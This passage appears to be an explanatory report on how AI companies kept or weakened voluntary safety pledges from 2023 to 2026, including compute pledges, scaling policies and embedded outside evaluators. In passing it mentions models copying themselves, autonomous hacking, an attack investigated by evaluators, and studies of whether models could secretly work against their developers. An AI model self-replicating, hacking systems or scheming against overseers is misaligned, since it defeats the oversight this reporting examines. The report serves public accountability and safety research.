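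A year after the commitments, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies had technically met most of them, often weakly. OpenAI offered rewards for reporting security flaws but excluded problems with its models. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse to do. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the first commitment lists this risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

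The companies' own accounts don't establish whether they kept their promises. When the Brennan Center for Justice asked signatories about their progress, Schrantz (2025) answered for Amazon that it had done "extensive in-house testing" of its Nova models and worked with other companies on tests for weapons and deception. Google addressed each commitment in turn, and under red teaming it listed tests of its frontier models and a $10 million fund for outside researchers. The fund is useful, but it is not a test of a Google model. Neither company included a test result in its answer on red teaming.

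Even full compliance would not show that the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before it promised the White House that it would use outside experts. Measuring a promise's effect requires knowing what the company would have done without it, and there is rarely public evidence of that.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a much more specific promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to work on controlling superintelligent AI. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

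OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the pledge would shrink as a share of the total as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the total.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received the computing power it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it dissolved the team to integrate its work into the rest of the company's research, which does not explain the reported shortfall in computing power.

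If Fortune's sources are right, this is the clearest broken promise of the period. It was one of the few promises that included a number, but outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept it, because the company did not publish how it divided its computing power.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements in time.

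Anthropic also promised in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This would have stopped it from building models at one level before working out how to recognize the next. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's policy at the time contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It had published that change, but mentioned the dropped promise only in a marked-up PDF linked from its list of policy versions.

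The October 2024 version also weakened the promise to pause. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable protection. In February 2026 it removed the old promise, and its new policy does not require it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

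That is a serious argument, and the race models support it. But leads in this industry are short, so the condition for a pause may rarely be met. The new policy also introduced regular risk reports, which METR has reviewed. Anthropic in effect replaced a promise to stop with a promise to disclose more about risks, which is easier to keep when rivals are close.

Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway. But because it had removed the promise, it could have ended the delay at any time without breaking its word.

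### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company could release only models whose risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or below. The 2025 version replaced these ratings with High and Critical thresholds. It also said that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a less careful rival releases a high-risk system.

OpenAI's reason was that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that danger. This is true in some cases. For example, a refusal by ChatGPT protects fewer people if anyone can already get help with a pathogen from a rival's model. It is less true if the two models have different weaknesses or if the rival's model has few users.

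OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival is very careless, OpenAI could do that and still be careless. The main safeguard is therefore the condition that the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it does.

Neither company broke its policy by rewriting it, since both had reserved the right to do so. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. They may still change a framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

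### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included most of the leading American developers as well as Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. They promised to publish safety frameworks that defined the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level.

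The Seoul promise is stronger than anything in the White House commitments because it sets conditions for releasing a model and covers development too. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 seems hard to reconcile with the promise, which has no exception for companies without a lead. OpenAI's clause raises the same problem. Either company could answer that a rival's behaviour affects which risks are tolerable, but then competition would weaken the thresholds when people most need them.

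The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so. Musk's xAI published a draft and promised to finish it within three months, but did not publish the final version until August.

### Independent ratings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against standards from other dangerous industries, and none got more than 35%. A low score means that the written framework is incomplete, but a company may take precautions that it didn't write down or ignore some that it did.

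The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, got a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the grades depend on the panel's judgement. But Wang and colleagues found a similar ranking with a different method, so the differences between companies are probably real, at least in what they publish.

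### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry made voluntary safety promises before AI companies did. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the industry's American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and emergencies. In its first decade the programme had no compulsory outside inspection and no real penalties.

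In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used data on toxic emissions to compare members of the programme with other chemical companies. They found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because companies can join to improve their reputation and leave the work to others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

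AI companies may do better than the chemical companies did, because there are only a few frontier developers and each is under close public attention, which makes it harder for one to go unnoticed among the rest. But King and Lenox could test the chemical companies' promises only because federal law made members and non-members report the same emissions. AI has no such record, though the incident reports that SB 53 requires could become one if California published enough detail and developers counted incidents in the same way.

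### Embedded evaluators in practice

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research, which does this kind of work, argues in its post *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face attack.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole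 reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted information.

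Anthropic's arrangements with other evaluators are more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. Evaluators wrote in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in it, but a large commercial partnership could compromise an evaluator just as much.

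OpenAI announced its programme with four organizations on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo has four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

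Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

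OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may do so, but the programme so far falls well short of what Altman promised two months earlier.

Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the firings give employees a reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator about a problem.

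Evaluators depend on the companies for access, and this can influence what they write even when nobody censors it. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

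### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, including the promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

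The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by covering training as well as release and by making a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. But none of its four layers requires companies to publish anything, whereas in 2023 the companies promised public reports on their models. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide with it what to examine.

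Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called this approach "self-policing". The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. ITPro reported that OpenAI has since presented its four evaluators as part of how it keeps the accord. The accord sets a lower standard than Altman's pledge, because it includes an independent assessment but not employee-like access for the assessors.

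### What an outsider can check

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What the company alone knows, unless an evaluator reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming of new models (2023) | Whether a report exists and when it came out | How hard the testers tried and what the company left out |
| 20% of computing power (2023) | Accounts from former staff | How much the team received |
| Safety frameworks (since 2023) | Every change in the published text | Whether staff followed the text |
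| Embedded evaluators (2026) | Who they are, their published terms and their reports | What the company did not show them |
| Internal monitoring under the accord (2026) | Incidents that reach outside systems | Incidents that stay inside the company |
| An outside auditor under the accord (2026) | Whether the company has named one | What the auditor found |
| A board committee under the accord (2026) | Who sits on it, if the company says so | What it learned and what it ordered |

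The most useful new source of information is evaluators' right to say what a company withheld. Readers know how much Anthropic cut from METR's earlier report only because METR was allowed to say so. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute in public. Outsiders could follow tests of specific claims much more easily than a general assurance that the controls work. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027, and its two reports are supposed to list the questions it could not assess.
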